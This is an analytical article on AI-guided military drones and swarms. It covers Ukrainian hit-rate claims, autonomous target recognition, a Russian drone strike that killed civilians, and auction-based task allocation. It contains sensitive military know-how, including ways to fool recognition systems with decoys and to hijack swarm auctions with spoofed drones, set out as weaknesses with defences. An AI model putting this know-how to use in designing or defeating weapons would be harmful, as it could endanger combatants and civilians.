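A basic tracker can follow a truck or any other object without identifying it. Tracking is difficult because the target's appearance keeps changing. Between 500 metres and 50 metres away, the image of the truck becomes ten times as wide, and when the truck turns a corner the camera shows its side instead of its back. The program therefore has to keep updating its stored picture, and each update can include a little of the road or the hedge. After enough of these small errors, it may be following the hedge. Smoke, a tree or a second truck of the same colour can also make it lose the target or switch to another.

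Even with a working radio link, the program has an advantage over a pilot. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, in which a truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres. While the link holds, the pilot can still make small corrections, such as steering towards the thinner armour on a tank. If the link fails, the drone will probably reach the vehicle but may not hit a weak spot. Ukrainian operators speak of hitting within a "reasonable radius".

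Automatic target recognition starts earlier in the attack. The software scans the picture for anything of interest, classifies what it finds and then follows it. It can put labelled boxes on the pilot's screen and let the pilot choose, or it can treat the first good match as the target.

CSIS describes a Ukrainian product, ZIR, that recognises infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, among other things, and can lock on from a kilometre away. The software could use a label such as "civilian car" to protect the car or to attack it, depending on what people tell it to do.

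### Six passes out of seven

In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, gave modules from seven companies the same test. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed, and the organisers recommended their modules for purchase.

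Three attempts give little information about any one module. Suppose a module hits with probability p, and one attempt does not affect the next. Its team can pass by hitting twice in a row (probability p²) or by missing one of the first two attempts and hitting on the third (probability 2p²(1 − p)), so its chance of passing is 3p² − 2p³. The table also gives the chance that at least six of seven teams pass if all their modules have the same p.

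| True hit rate | One team passes | At least six of seven pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 60% | 65% | 23% |
| 70% | 78% | 53% |
| 80% | 90% | 84% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

A module that hits only half the time has an even chance of being recommended. But six of the seven modules passed, which would have been quite surprising if they all hit only half the time, so as a group they probably do better than that under the test conditions. The trial can't rank the companies, though. If all seven modules hit 80% of the time, it is slightly more likely than not that at least one would fail, so the company that failed may have had as good a product as the others. Measuring a hit rate of 80% to within ten points either way would take about 60 attempts per module.

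The 500-metre rule makes sense. CSIS reports that Russia's portable jammers protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, and a drone that locks on from further out can cross that zone without its pilot. But the ministry does not mention jamming, smoke, bad weather or decoys in the September test. Its April 2026 trial did include jamming, but Ukrinform's *New-generation Ukrainian FPV drones tested at proving ground* reports only that some of the systems completed every task, and mentions no pass rule. A trial that combined April's jamming with September's rules would have been more informative than either.

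The ministry does not mention any other vehicles on the range either, so the trial probably tested only whether a module could hit a vehicle, not whether it could pick the right one. That is a reasonable test for a module that follows a pilot's choice of target, but it would be a poor basis for buying one that chooses targets itself.

### Hit counts and hit rates

The ministry also announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year, but it gave no starting figure. *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026) reports that the ministry's count of hits by all drones rose from 105,800 in January to 200,218 in June. If the tenfold claim compares one month with another, and the total has stayed near its June level, AI-guided hits could have risen from 200 to 2,000, about 1% of the total, or from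 10,000 to 100,000, about half of it.

The increase probably means that units use AI guidance much more, because it is far larger than the increase in drone hits overall. It doesn't show that the guidance has improved, since units that fly ten times as many missions with the same modules will score about ten times as many hits. Calculating a hit rate would also require the number of misses, which the ministry did not publish.

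A widely repeated comparison of drone hit rates with and without AI seems to come from Reuters' *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones* (2024), which the Kyiv Post also ran. Max Makarchuk, who led Brave1's work on AI, told Reuters that most FPV units hit their targets 30–50% of the time and that new pilots might manage only 10%. He predicted that AI-operated drones could reach around 80%. The Christian Science Monitor repeated that figure in November, also as a prediction.

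By March 2025, CSIS had published an estimate of actual results, not a prediction. It put the success rate at around 10–20% without autonomous navigation and 70–80% with it. Makarchuk had given a rate of 30–50% for most units, but the operators who spoke to CSIS gave that rate only for highly skilled pilots and put most missions at 10–15%. Jamming may have worsened in between, or the two sources may have had different units in mind. CSIS summarises the improvement as three to four times, although its ranges allow for 3.5 to 8 times.

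CSIS adds that a unit with AI guidance often needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This could be the same estimate in another form rather than separate evidence, since a 12% success rate means about eight drones per hit and a 75% rate means about 1.3. No independent measurement seems to have appeared since. The 80% figure is best treated as a 2024 forecast, supported by later estimates from people who use or sell the equipment.

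It is also unclear which failures these rates include. A drone may crash on take-off, lose its link on the way, run out of battery or never find a target, and guidance in the last 500 metres prevents none of these failures. If 60% of drones get close enough to lock on and 80% of those hit, 48% of missions succeed. Even if the guidance never missed, at least 80% of drones would have to reach the target area for 80% of all missions to succeed. Some of the gap between 80% and the older figures may therefore come from counting only drones that got within range.

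The modules would be worth buying even if they raised the hit rate to much less than 80%. The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100, according to CSIS. If a drone costs $500, a $100 module pays for itself once it raises the hit rate from 30% to more than 36%. Steering to a chosen target also takes less practice with these modules, and CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with such functions in anything from 30 minutes to a day. These are good reasons to expect the technology to be useful, even though nobody outside the Ukrainian forces knows how often it works.

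### Interceptors

AI guidance is easiest to justify against targets in the air. The Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, has a distinctive shape and usually appears against an empty background. Ukraine has closed its airspace to civilian flights since 2022, so there is little civilian traffic to mistake for a Shahed. A mistaken lock mainly endangers Ukraine's own aircraft and drones. The commander of the country's drone forces told CSIS that friendly jamming already disrupts Ukrainian drones frequently. Falling wreckage can also kill people, but a Shahed that gets through is usually worse.

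In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that an interceptor system had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed-destroyer drones undergo combat testing in Kharkiv region* reports that the system automates 95% of the work of an interception, from launch to the destruction of the Shahed. Fedorov did not say how many interceptions succeeded. An operator watches the incoming drones, selects one and gives the command. The software then guides the interceptor, recognises the Shahed and homes in. The operator's part takes a few seconds but includes choosing the target, so the system is a semi-autonomous weapon under the US definition.

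Russia is making these targets harder to hit. Its use of jet-powered drones grew fivefold between June and July 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Has Quintupled Use of Jet-Powered Drones Against Ukraine* (2026). Suppose an interceptor flying at 80 metres a second spots a drone 500 metres ahead, coming straight towards it. They meet in 3.8 seconds if the drone is flying at 50 metres a second, and in 2.5 seconds if it is flying at 120. A person can hardly correct the steering in that time, and an interceptor that misses the faster drone can't turn round and catch it. Better software can help with steering in those last seconds, but it can't increase the interceptor's speed.

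The Fourth Law wants to go further, with sentry drones that would stand in front of a trench, watch the sky and launch themselves at incoming FPV drones without a person approving each attack. Like Phalanx, they would engage only nearby flying objects, and only after a person had switched them on. They would need a dependable way to recognise the unit's own drones, which look much like the enemy's. If that problem is solved, direct control by a narrow model seems quite sensible here.

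### Choosing among targets at long range

Since the spring of 2026, Ukraine has used drones such as the US-developed Hornet against Russian supply traffic far behind the front. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, gives their range as 30 to 200 km and reports that analysts assessed 130 strikes on logistics vehicles in May. It says the drones home in on their targets "semi-autonomously".

Nick Brown of the defence intelligence company Janes told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of AI-powered drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, and that AI then directs them on to Russian military targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). If no operator confirms the targets, these drones are autonomous weapons under the US directive.

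Both accounts may be right about different flights, or about different parts of the same flight. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes an expert who says software is used in practically every published long-range strike on Russian logistics. When the operator can no longer fully control the drone because it is too far away or events move too fast, the software guides it to the target. The expert added that a drone can carry a database of images of tanks, armoured vehicles and special transport and perform its task independently.

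The defence ministry maintains that a human still makes the decision to strike. This is true when the operator of a Hornet drone has confirmed a truck on the screen. If the drone has lost contact with its operator and found a truck by itself, the claim is true only if sending the drone to the district counts as deciding to strike.

Outsiders can learn little about such cases from the published results, because units have an incentive to release video of burning fuel trucks but not of mistakes. Records of error are scarcest for the flights on which software has the most freedom, since a drone that has lost its link sends no video and its own side may never find out what it hit.

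At least until early 2025, Ukraine kept people closely involved in its most ambitious strikes. The Lyutyi drone, reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flew parts of its route autonomously, but an operator mostly flew the final approach by hand. One operator told CSIS about a target over 1,250 km away and mission plans of 15 to 20 pages. Planners can prepare in that detail because refineries don't move. It is much more tempting to let the drone decide immediately when the target is a supply convoy that may be gone in an hour.

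### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

Russia has tested drones that pick their own aim point, apparently with fatal results. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone in the city of Zaporizhzhia failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Its operators had programmed it to fly to a petrol station, where its software was to choose the exact target, probably propane tanks. Ukrainian officials and investigators gave this account to the New York Times (Kramer 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

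Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's link, and that none of the half-dozen in the group was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside, with terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drones had been trained to attack.

The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but a drone flying to stored coordinates wouldn't need antennas either. The argument that the software chose the target rests on its code, and the published descriptions of that code come from the Ukrainian side. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but the reporters did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The software probably did choose the target, since the evidence is consistent and Russia had been testing similar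 systems for months.

The crash provides little evidence about target recognition, because the drone hit a wall before it reached any propane tank. Better recognition would not have made the attack acceptable. People had sent the drone to a petrol station in a city, and with a perfect program it would have blown up the tanks there.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Fedorov said Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system on fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. These accounts are hard to reconcile with CSIS's finding in March 2025 that such autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back* reports that Fedorov also said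 the Crimean tests had killed no civilians, but his statement has not been independently verified.

### How machine vision goes wrong

Both armies put out decoys such as inflatable tanks and dummy guns, which CSIS reports confuse both people and algorithms. CSIS also suggests that AI can detect subtle differences that a tired observer would miss. That advantage may last only until the other side builds a better decoy and developers have to retrain the model on new images. Heat cameras help because they can show whether a vehicle's engine has run recently, but a decoy can contain a heater.

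Camouflage hides real targets, and so do fog, rain, snow and darkness, which weaken ordinary and infrared cameras. Missing a target wastes a drone if the software then stops searching, but it becomes dangerous if the software is programmed to keep searching and accepts a less certain match.

Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have also put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to disguise them from image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware. It is not publicly known whether this works, but the idea is sound because a recognition program depends on the images it learned from. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone in the July strike had been trained in virtual reality, where simulated tanks are unlikely to have crumpled plastic around them. The same weakness could endanger civilians, since an ordinary car with a ladder and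 a tarpaulin on its roof may also be unlike anything in the training images.

Civilian vehicles that look like military ones are the hardest problem, because often there is no visible difference. Armies carry supplies in ordinary vans and pickups, and a camera image can't show whether a van contains shells or bread.

Even where military vehicles do look different, how often a program flags the wrong vehicle depends heavily on the traffic. Suppose a program flags 90% of military trucks and wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles. Near the front, where perhaps half the traffic is military, about 98% of the vehicles it flags are military. The share falls to 70% on a road further back where one vehicle in 20 is military, and to 31% where it is one in 100. On that last road, a drone that attacks whatever the program flags will hit civilians more than twice as often as soldiers. Testers couldn't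 predict these differences from a good score on a test range near Kyiv unless they also counted false alarms and knew the mix of traffic where the drone would be used.

In *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* ("An expert explained how American Hornet drones are guided"), Russian state television claims that Hornets use AI to target civilian sites and buses (Feshchuk, 2026). But the expert it quotes, the head of a Russian drone company, says only that a bus could come under attack, and gives no example. The article is therefore not evidence that such targeting has happened, though the danger it describes is real.

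Long unsupervised flights add navigation errors. If a drone's estimate of its position drifts by 1% of the distance flown, the estimate is 2 km off after 200 km. The drone can correct this by comparing its camera image with stored maps, but not in fog or over a landscape that snow or shelling has changed. It may then search the wrong stretch of road even if its recognition program works perfectly. At 200 km/h, the flight also takes an hour, and the troops its operators saw may have left by then.

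### Why Ukrainian experts want to keep an operator

An expert in UNN's article says one reason to keep people involved is that a drone flying 200 km on its own may develop a fault and start to threaten friendly troops or civilians. The expert does not expect operators to disappear even in the medium term.

Military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that the software compares camera images with stored examples and steers towards a match, without understanding the situation as an operator does. This limitation is as much a military objection to full autonomy as a moral one. An operator can recognise that the third truck in a convoy is a fuel tanker, or that a tank left in the same field for a week with its hatch open is a wreck. A program that attacks the closest match may waste the drone on the wreck. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming is forcing AI drones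 in Ukraine"), likewise judges that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

Manufacturers have a commercial interest in promising more, so their caution carries some weight. Iryna Terekh, chief executive of the missile and drone maker Fire Point, told UNN that her company uses image matching to correct the final approach but that a person should make the final decision. Fire Point has both in-the-loop and on-the-loop arrangements, but Terekh said this kind of final approach requires a person in the loop for now.

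Ukraine is under strong pressure to automate combat. It has fewer soldiers than Russia, drone pilots are prime targets, and CSIS found broad agreement among Ukrainian commanders that machines should replace people in direct combat wherever possible. But a pilot can leave the trench and still decide what to attack, by controlling the drone from further back over a fibre-optic cable or satellite link. With tracking software, the pilot only has to find and mark the target, which leaves more attention for checking what it is.

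Where the link is bound to fail, the expert who warned about the 200 km flight suggests a compromise in which the operator guides the drone to the target area and the drone then searches by itself. The drone still selects the target autonomously, but under much better conditions, because the operator has recently seen the place, knows roughly what traffic is there and can confine the search to a kilometre of road for two or three minutes.

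## Swarm demonstrations and the problem of controlling many drones

A pilot whose drone finishes the attack by itself still flies one drone at a time. Even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. An army that wants hundreds of drones in the air at once may therefore have enough drones but too few people to operate them. Swarm software is meant to solve this by letting one person direct a group.

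### Mass attacks, light shows and swarms

When fifty pilots each fly a drone at the same trench, they are carrying out a mass attack. The drones share no information, and each needs its own pilot and radio link. Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's head of electronic warfare, told Janes that Russia could launch many drones this way but had not yet achieved swarming. He said Russian units struggled to use more than ten piloted drones against one distant area.

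A drone light show may have one operator and thousands of drones, but the drones mostly follow paths that designers planned beforehand. Swarm Defense (2026), a Detroit company that grew out of a light-show business, says its software lets one operator control thousands of drones without collisions. That may well be true, but avoiding collisions is much easier than deciding what to attack, and light-show drones don't have to cope with jamming or enemy fire.

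Drones in a swarm share information and divide tasks among themselves, so if one crashes, another can take over its job. Some weapons coordinate to a limited extent without communicating with each other. Britain's Brimstone missiles can be fired in a salvo, with the first taking the most important target, the second the next, and so on. The Straits Times describes a Russian attack drone, the V2U, whose wings are painted in different colours to show each drone's place in the attack order. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it attacks the same target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move up out of turn, and the drones behind will follow it.

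The United States has mostly focused on buying drones in large numbers, but they can't operate as a swarm without software to coordinate them. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that the Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, was supposed to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026. The programme missed important delivery dates, according to Developments Today's *Pentagon Launches $100 Million Challenge to Master Drone Swarm Warfare*. *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, a 2026 memo from the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name), acknowledges that the country has been slow to field such systems at scale. A newer programme, Drone Dominance, is due to deliver 340,000 drones by January 2028. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone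 Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) puts the planned purchase from the winners of its second contest at about 60,000. According to Swarm Defense, only the last two of Drone Dominance's four phases require an operator to handle several drones at once.

### Deciding which drone goes where

With central control, one computer tracks every drone's position and battery, assigns tasks and sends the orders. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes a dispatcher program that gives each job to the nearest free vehicles with the right equipment. People can easily see which jobs such a program has assigned to which vehicles, and why, but the whole swarm depends on one computer and the links to it.

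With control through neighbours, each drone follows a few rules about the drones closest to it, such as keeping ten metres away, matching their speed and not searching ground they have already covered. No drone has complete information. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a version in which each robot compares where the group has been with where the operator wants it to look, then heads for the gaps. At worst, the swarm does as well as a single robot would. This approach suits searching but is less suitable when each target needs exactly one drone.

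An auction deals with that problem. Each drone bids the time or other resources it would need for a job, and the lowest bid wins. Suppose an operator has approved three targets and has three attack drones, each of which can strike once. The drones bid their flight times in seconds.

| Drone | Radar | Gun | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 25 | 60 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 45 | 40 |

*Auction algorithm sensitivity for multi-robot task allocation* (2023) gives a simple rule in which robots bid on every open task in each round, and the lowest bid across all tasks wins. Here, a drone also drops out of the bidding once it has won.

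1. All three drones bid on all three targets. The lowest of the nine bids is A's 20 seconds for the radar, so A gets the radar.
2. B and C bid on the gun and the truck. C's 40 seconds for the truck is the lowest bid, so C gets the truck.
3. Only B and the gun are left. B gets the gun, at 60 seconds.

Every target now has one drone, and the flights add up to 120 seconds. If A had taken the gun and B the radar, the total would have been 95 seconds, and the last strike would have come after 40 seconds instead of 60. The auction missed this better assignment because it accepted the lowest bid each time without looking ahead. With three drones, a computer can check all six possible assignments. With 100 drones and 100 targets, standard methods find the best assignment in roughly a million steps, because the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of drones. A small computer can do this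 in well under a second.

Nothing in this arithmetic depends on what the truck is carrying. The operator had to settle that before putting it on the list.

### How much the drones have to say

If every pair among 100 drones has its own link, there are 100 × 99 / 2, or 4,950 links. If each drone communicates with only six neighbours, there are 100 × 6 / 2, or 300. Central control needs just 100, one per drone, although some may be long. Communicating only with neighbours causes delay, since a message from one edge of the group may need a dozen relays to reach the other. The delay matters for auctions, because the drones need to receive each other's bids. *Multi-Agent Algorithms for Collective Behavior* (2021), a survey of group control methods, calls the communication requirements of auctions demanding for this reason.

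The type of data the drones send matters even more than the number of links they have. A report with a drone's position, battery level and current job fits into about 100 bytes. If 100 drones each send one every second, the total is 80 kilobits a second. If each drone instead sent video at 4 megabits a second, the total would be 400 megabits a second, 5,000 times as much. This is a good reason for drones to analyse their pictures on board and send only what they found and where. If a person has to check a target, one compressed still of 50 kilobytes uses as much data as a tenth of a second of that video.

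Even small messages can clog a radio channel, because nearby radios have to take turns. Engineers at the US company Northrop Grumman found that standard robot messaging software stopped working properly beyond a few tens of vehicles, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). So many radios tried to transmit at once that messages got lost, and resending them made the congestion worse. The engineers wrote their own software, which sends one message to the whole group instead of a copy to each member. For 100 drones each reporting once a second, this cuts traffic from 9,900 messages a second to 100. They also chose a central auction, partly to reduce traffic.

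### When jamming splits the group

Jamming may split a swarm into groups that still work separately. Suppose drone A in the example loses contact with the other two before the auction starts. It still picks the radar. B and C hold their own auction, in which B wins the radar with its bid of 25 seconds and C takes the truck. Two drones now attack the radar and none attacks the gun, though each drone chose correctly based on the information it had. *Greedy Decentralized Auction-based Task Allocation for Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) describes a similar case, in which two agents that can't communicate choose the same task and each calculates that it will receive the whole reward.

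In *CC-OPI*, Liu and Zhang (2026) simulated rescue drones whose radios reached only 250 metres, so the group kept breaking up and re-forming. Their method completed about 80% of the tasks, around seven percentage points more than two standard methods that also replanned in flight and roughly 20 points more than methods that fixed the whole plan before take-off. It favours giving each drone tasks near its home area, so separated groups are less likely to pursue the same one. A drone on its final approach also keeps its task when the groups reconnect, even if another drone now has a better bid. Without this rule, drones can switch back and forth between two tasks and miss both deadlines.

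These results probably overstate how well a swarm would perform in combat. A rescue drone that finds its job already done can move on to the next one, but an attack drone can do so only if it recognises that its target is already wrecked, and in war the enemy also shoots drones down. The ranking of methods may change as well. *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024) summarises a comparison of six auction types, many of which did about equally well with perfect communication but got worse in different ways as messages went missing. An army that tests swarm software with undisturbed radios could easily buy a system that performs poorly when messages are lost.

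According to Mediafax's *Noul război* ("The new war"), Lockheed Martin says its defensive swarm kept formation in a September exercise while some drones were temporarily out of contact. Keeping formation is easier than dividing targets among the drones, because a drone can hold its place for a few seconds from memory.

A split also makes an attack harder to call off. The order to stop has to reach at least one drone in every fragment, and that drone can then pass it on to the others. A fragment that doesn't receive the order will keep working through its list.

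### 174 vehicles and one operator

The best-documented large trials were part of OFFSET, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA wanted to launch 250 air and ground robots into a built-up area. At the final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021, the Northrop Grumman team brought 274 vehicles, and one operator with a laptop and a mouse controlled 174 of them at once. The operator drew areas and routes on a map and attached a tactic to each. For one opening plan, which sent out all the available vehicles, the operator drew 14 shapes and used nine tactics.

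About a dozen people supported the operator. A commander decided what the swarm should do, an engineer monitored the vehicles' condition, an officer ran the field team, and eight or nine others handled logistics, deployment and safety. The team also included a network specialist. That makes about one person for every 13 vehicles, which is still far fewer people than one pilot per vehicle would require.

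The test conditions were also favourable. The site was about 300 metres across, and the organisers supplied maps of its walls, kerbs and power lines. Printed markers similar to QR codes represented bombs, enemies and other objects, and the robots "fired" by Bluetooth. In one run, 100 vehicles found 600 markers in about 20 minutes, but a printed marker is much easier to recognise than a camouflaged gun. The team mostly did reconnaissance, because its ground robots couldn't steer precisely enough to enter buildings. Most failures occurred when a single vehicle misjudged its position or couldn't find a way through. The assignment software reassigned the work to other vehicles, which suggests that dividing up tasks was not the hardest part. But if the central program failed or lost contact with the vehicles, nobody could give them new orders.

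Brown and Adams describe a second team, which had hoped for at least 250 vehicles and had 183. Its commander directed them in virtual reality through a single mobile-phone base station, and each vehicle needed a direct line of sight to it. Satellite positioning could be off by 5 metres, so the crew parked the vehicles 5 metres apart. At that spacing, the team's 139 aircraft alone take up about half a football pitch. Drones whose path was blocked had to hover while they searched for another route, and their batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

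### Small swarms in combat

According to The Straits Times, Israel was the first to use a drone swarm in combat, in Gaza in 2021, to find teams firing rockets, though it is unclear how the drones communicated. The first known routine use of swarms was in Ukraine, with software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. The drones can set the order of attack among themselves and adapt when a battery runs low, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025).

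These swarms are small. In a common mission, a scout drone maps a route to an assigned area, and two bombers work out when and how to drop their bombs. Ukrainian units had flown more than a hundred such operations by September 2025, according to UNITED24 Media, which cites the same report. A Ukrainian officer told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that his unit typically used three drones, that others used up to eight, and that the software had been tested with 25. The mission takes a planner, an operator and a navigator, compared with nine people without the software. That is still one person per drone. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that early missions overloaded the radio network and that Swarmer says humans approve the strikes.

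Swarmer's own figures are much larger. Its founder, Serhii Kupriienko, told Defense One (2025) that front-line users had carried out more than 70,000 operations with the software, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) gave a figure of more than 82,000 combat missions a month later. The most likely explanation for the gap between these numbers and the hundred or so swarm operations is that nearly all the missions used the software for single drones or for planning. Kupriienko also said that one operator could control 20 or more drones but that the real numbers were lower. He thinks the main obstacle is physical preparation, because every drone needs a team to get it ready.

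Another Ukrainian system, Pasika, flies FPV drones to a chosen area, where they circle and stay in radio contact until an operator gives them targets. A National Guard operator told The Straits Times that it had been highly effective against massed assaults that might have been too fast for individual drones. This is one user's opinion, but the explanation makes sense because drones already circling overhead can strike sooner than drones on the ground.

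*The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. It warns against taking this as proof that swarms have no value, partly because networking has improved so much. That seems fair, but the case for large swarms still rests on trials.

### Trials in 2026

In early 2026, the Pentagon published video of one soldier supervising three armed drones that hit three targets at the same time. CHIP.pl's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026) ("Three targets engaged at once for the first time in history") calls it probably the first documented lethal attack of this kind under one person's control. Auterion's Nemyx software runs on every drone, and each drone continues its task if it loses contact with the operator. The operator picked the targets,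 while the software handled the routes, spacing and final approach, according to Kiến Thức's *Auterion thử nghiệm bầy đàn drone Skynode tấn công đa mục tiêu* ("Auterion tests Skynode drone swarm in multi-target attack"). Because a person chose each target, this would be a semi-autonomous weapon under the US directive.

Swarm Aero (2026) says that one operator used its software to direct seven different air and sea platforms in a US Navy experiment at Key West, and that all three live shots hit. A system that hits only half the time would hit with all three shots in one trial out of eight, on average. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Pentagon picked 25 companies from 133 submissions for a further trial in Florida in June. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) describes a live-fire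 demonstration in November in which the US Army combined coordinated drone strikes with ground robots and existing missiles.

Britain's trials were smaller but longer. Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, reports eight weeks of army experiments with eight drones. Soldiers had time to find the swarm's weaknesses, which a one-day demonstration for visitors rarely allows.

Less evidence is available for China. Developments Today's *Beyond Buying Drones* mentions large swarms in Chinese military exercises and civilian shows but gives no numbers or conditions. The state-owned electronics group CETC announced in 2017 that it had flown 119 fixed-wing drones together. Launching that many aircraft and keeping them apart is an achievement, but it doesn't show that the drones could find targets and divide them up under jamming.

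| Case | Drones or vehicles | People | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northrop Grumman in OFFSET, 2021 | 174 at once | One operator, about a dozen others | Test with simulated weapons |
| Swarmer in Ukraine, since 2025 | Usually 3, up to 8 | Crew of three | Combat |
| Auterion in the US, 2026 | 3 | One operator chose the targets | Live-fire test |
| British Army, 2026 | 8 | Army operators | Field trial |
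| Swarmer's potential | 20 or more | One operator | Company claim |
| Swarm Defense | Thousands | One operator | Company claim based on light shows |

Combat use is at the small end of this table, and the numbers rise as the conditions get easier.

### Spoken orders

In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest worth up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's spoken or written intent into tasks for a mixed group of drones. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who wanted people to state effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus. The software is meant to let any service member do this without special training, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*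 (2026). Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) describes the contest as a move beyond buying drones in bulk.

SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI entered the Pentagon's $100 million drone challenge, according to DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026). Miller's *OpenAI Ventures into Military Tech with Drone Control Challenge* (2026) reports that OpenAI's part is limited to converting voice commands into instructions. On 19 November the Pentagon announced that the programme had moved forward, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators ran live tests of the entries, but that the department will publish the results only when the competition ends. Until then, outsiders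 can't tell how often the software misunderstands an order.

In company footage described by NextGen Defense, people gave orders to Scout AI's Fury system, which confirmed them and sent several ground vehicles into hidden positions. Drones took off from the vehicles and searched for the target. One drone attacked it while another watched and produced a report.

### Does a swarm need a general model in charge?

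The OFFSET trials are good evidence that a large swarm doesn't need a large language model to run it, despite the impression Fury might give. A year before ChatGPT existed, one operator in the trials directed 174 vehicles using drawn shapes, a list of tactics and an auction. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* points out that commercial control software such as Anduril's Lattice already lets operators task groups of vehicles at a high level without relying on plain language. Dividing known targets among known drones is a narrow problem, and a computer can calculate a score for each possible assignment. A language model would be slower at this and harder to check.

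A general model could be useful one step earlier, by translating orders into a form that ordinary software can use. The order "Hit the guns north of the river before six, stay away from the school and keep two drones back" would become a type of target, a boundary on a map, a deadline, a forbidden zone and a reserve of two. A language model can do this quickly, before the auction starts.

Orders leave out details. If a commander tells drones to stay away from the school, there may be two schools, and "stay away" could mean 50 metres or 500. If the model guesses, it makes part of the command decision. Each mistake can also affect many drones. If a model misreads one order in a hundred, a headquarters that gives 200 orders a day can expect two to be misread, and each might go to ten drones.

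The obvious safeguard is to draw the result on a map and have the commander confirm it before any drones fly. Checking three marked targets and a red circle round the school takes a few seconds. Nobody can check a hundred routes that way, so the commander should confirm the targets and limits and leave the routes to the software. Even this stops working if the targets come too fast, since an operator who has to approve 20 in a minute has three seconds for each. A button is better than a spoken command for stopping an attack, because it can't be misheard.

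### Faults that spread

Drones that run the same software are more likely than human pilots to all make the same mistake. Suppose a recognition program mistakes a certain kind of bus for a military truck 5% of the time. If three drones made their errors independently, all three would be wrong about a bus only once in 8,000 cases. But three copies of one program will usually give the same answer about the same bus in the same light, so all three could be wrong in close to one case in 20. A vote among identical drones is therefore a poor check, and a different kind of sensor or a person looking at the picture is a better one.

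Northrop Grumman's team could load new software onto 50 vehicles in 5 to 15 minutes, and a faulty update could spread just as quickly. During the final exercise, the team wrote a new landing tactic, tested it in simulation within two hours and used it with more than 70 aircraft the same day. Two hours of simulation would be far too little for drones carrying live warheads.

An enemy could also join the auction. In the example with three drones, a false drone that claims to be one second from the radar would win that task, and the real drones would leave the radar alone. Three false drones could protect all three targets. Northrop Grumman's command software automatically added any vehicle that sent the right status message to its list, which is convenient for trials but safe only if nobody else can get onto the network. Encryption and digital signatures keep most impostors out. They help less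 if the enemy recovers a crashed drone with working keys, so each drone needs its own key, which the others can stop accepting. The swarm should also reopen a task if the drone that won it doesn't report a strike in time.

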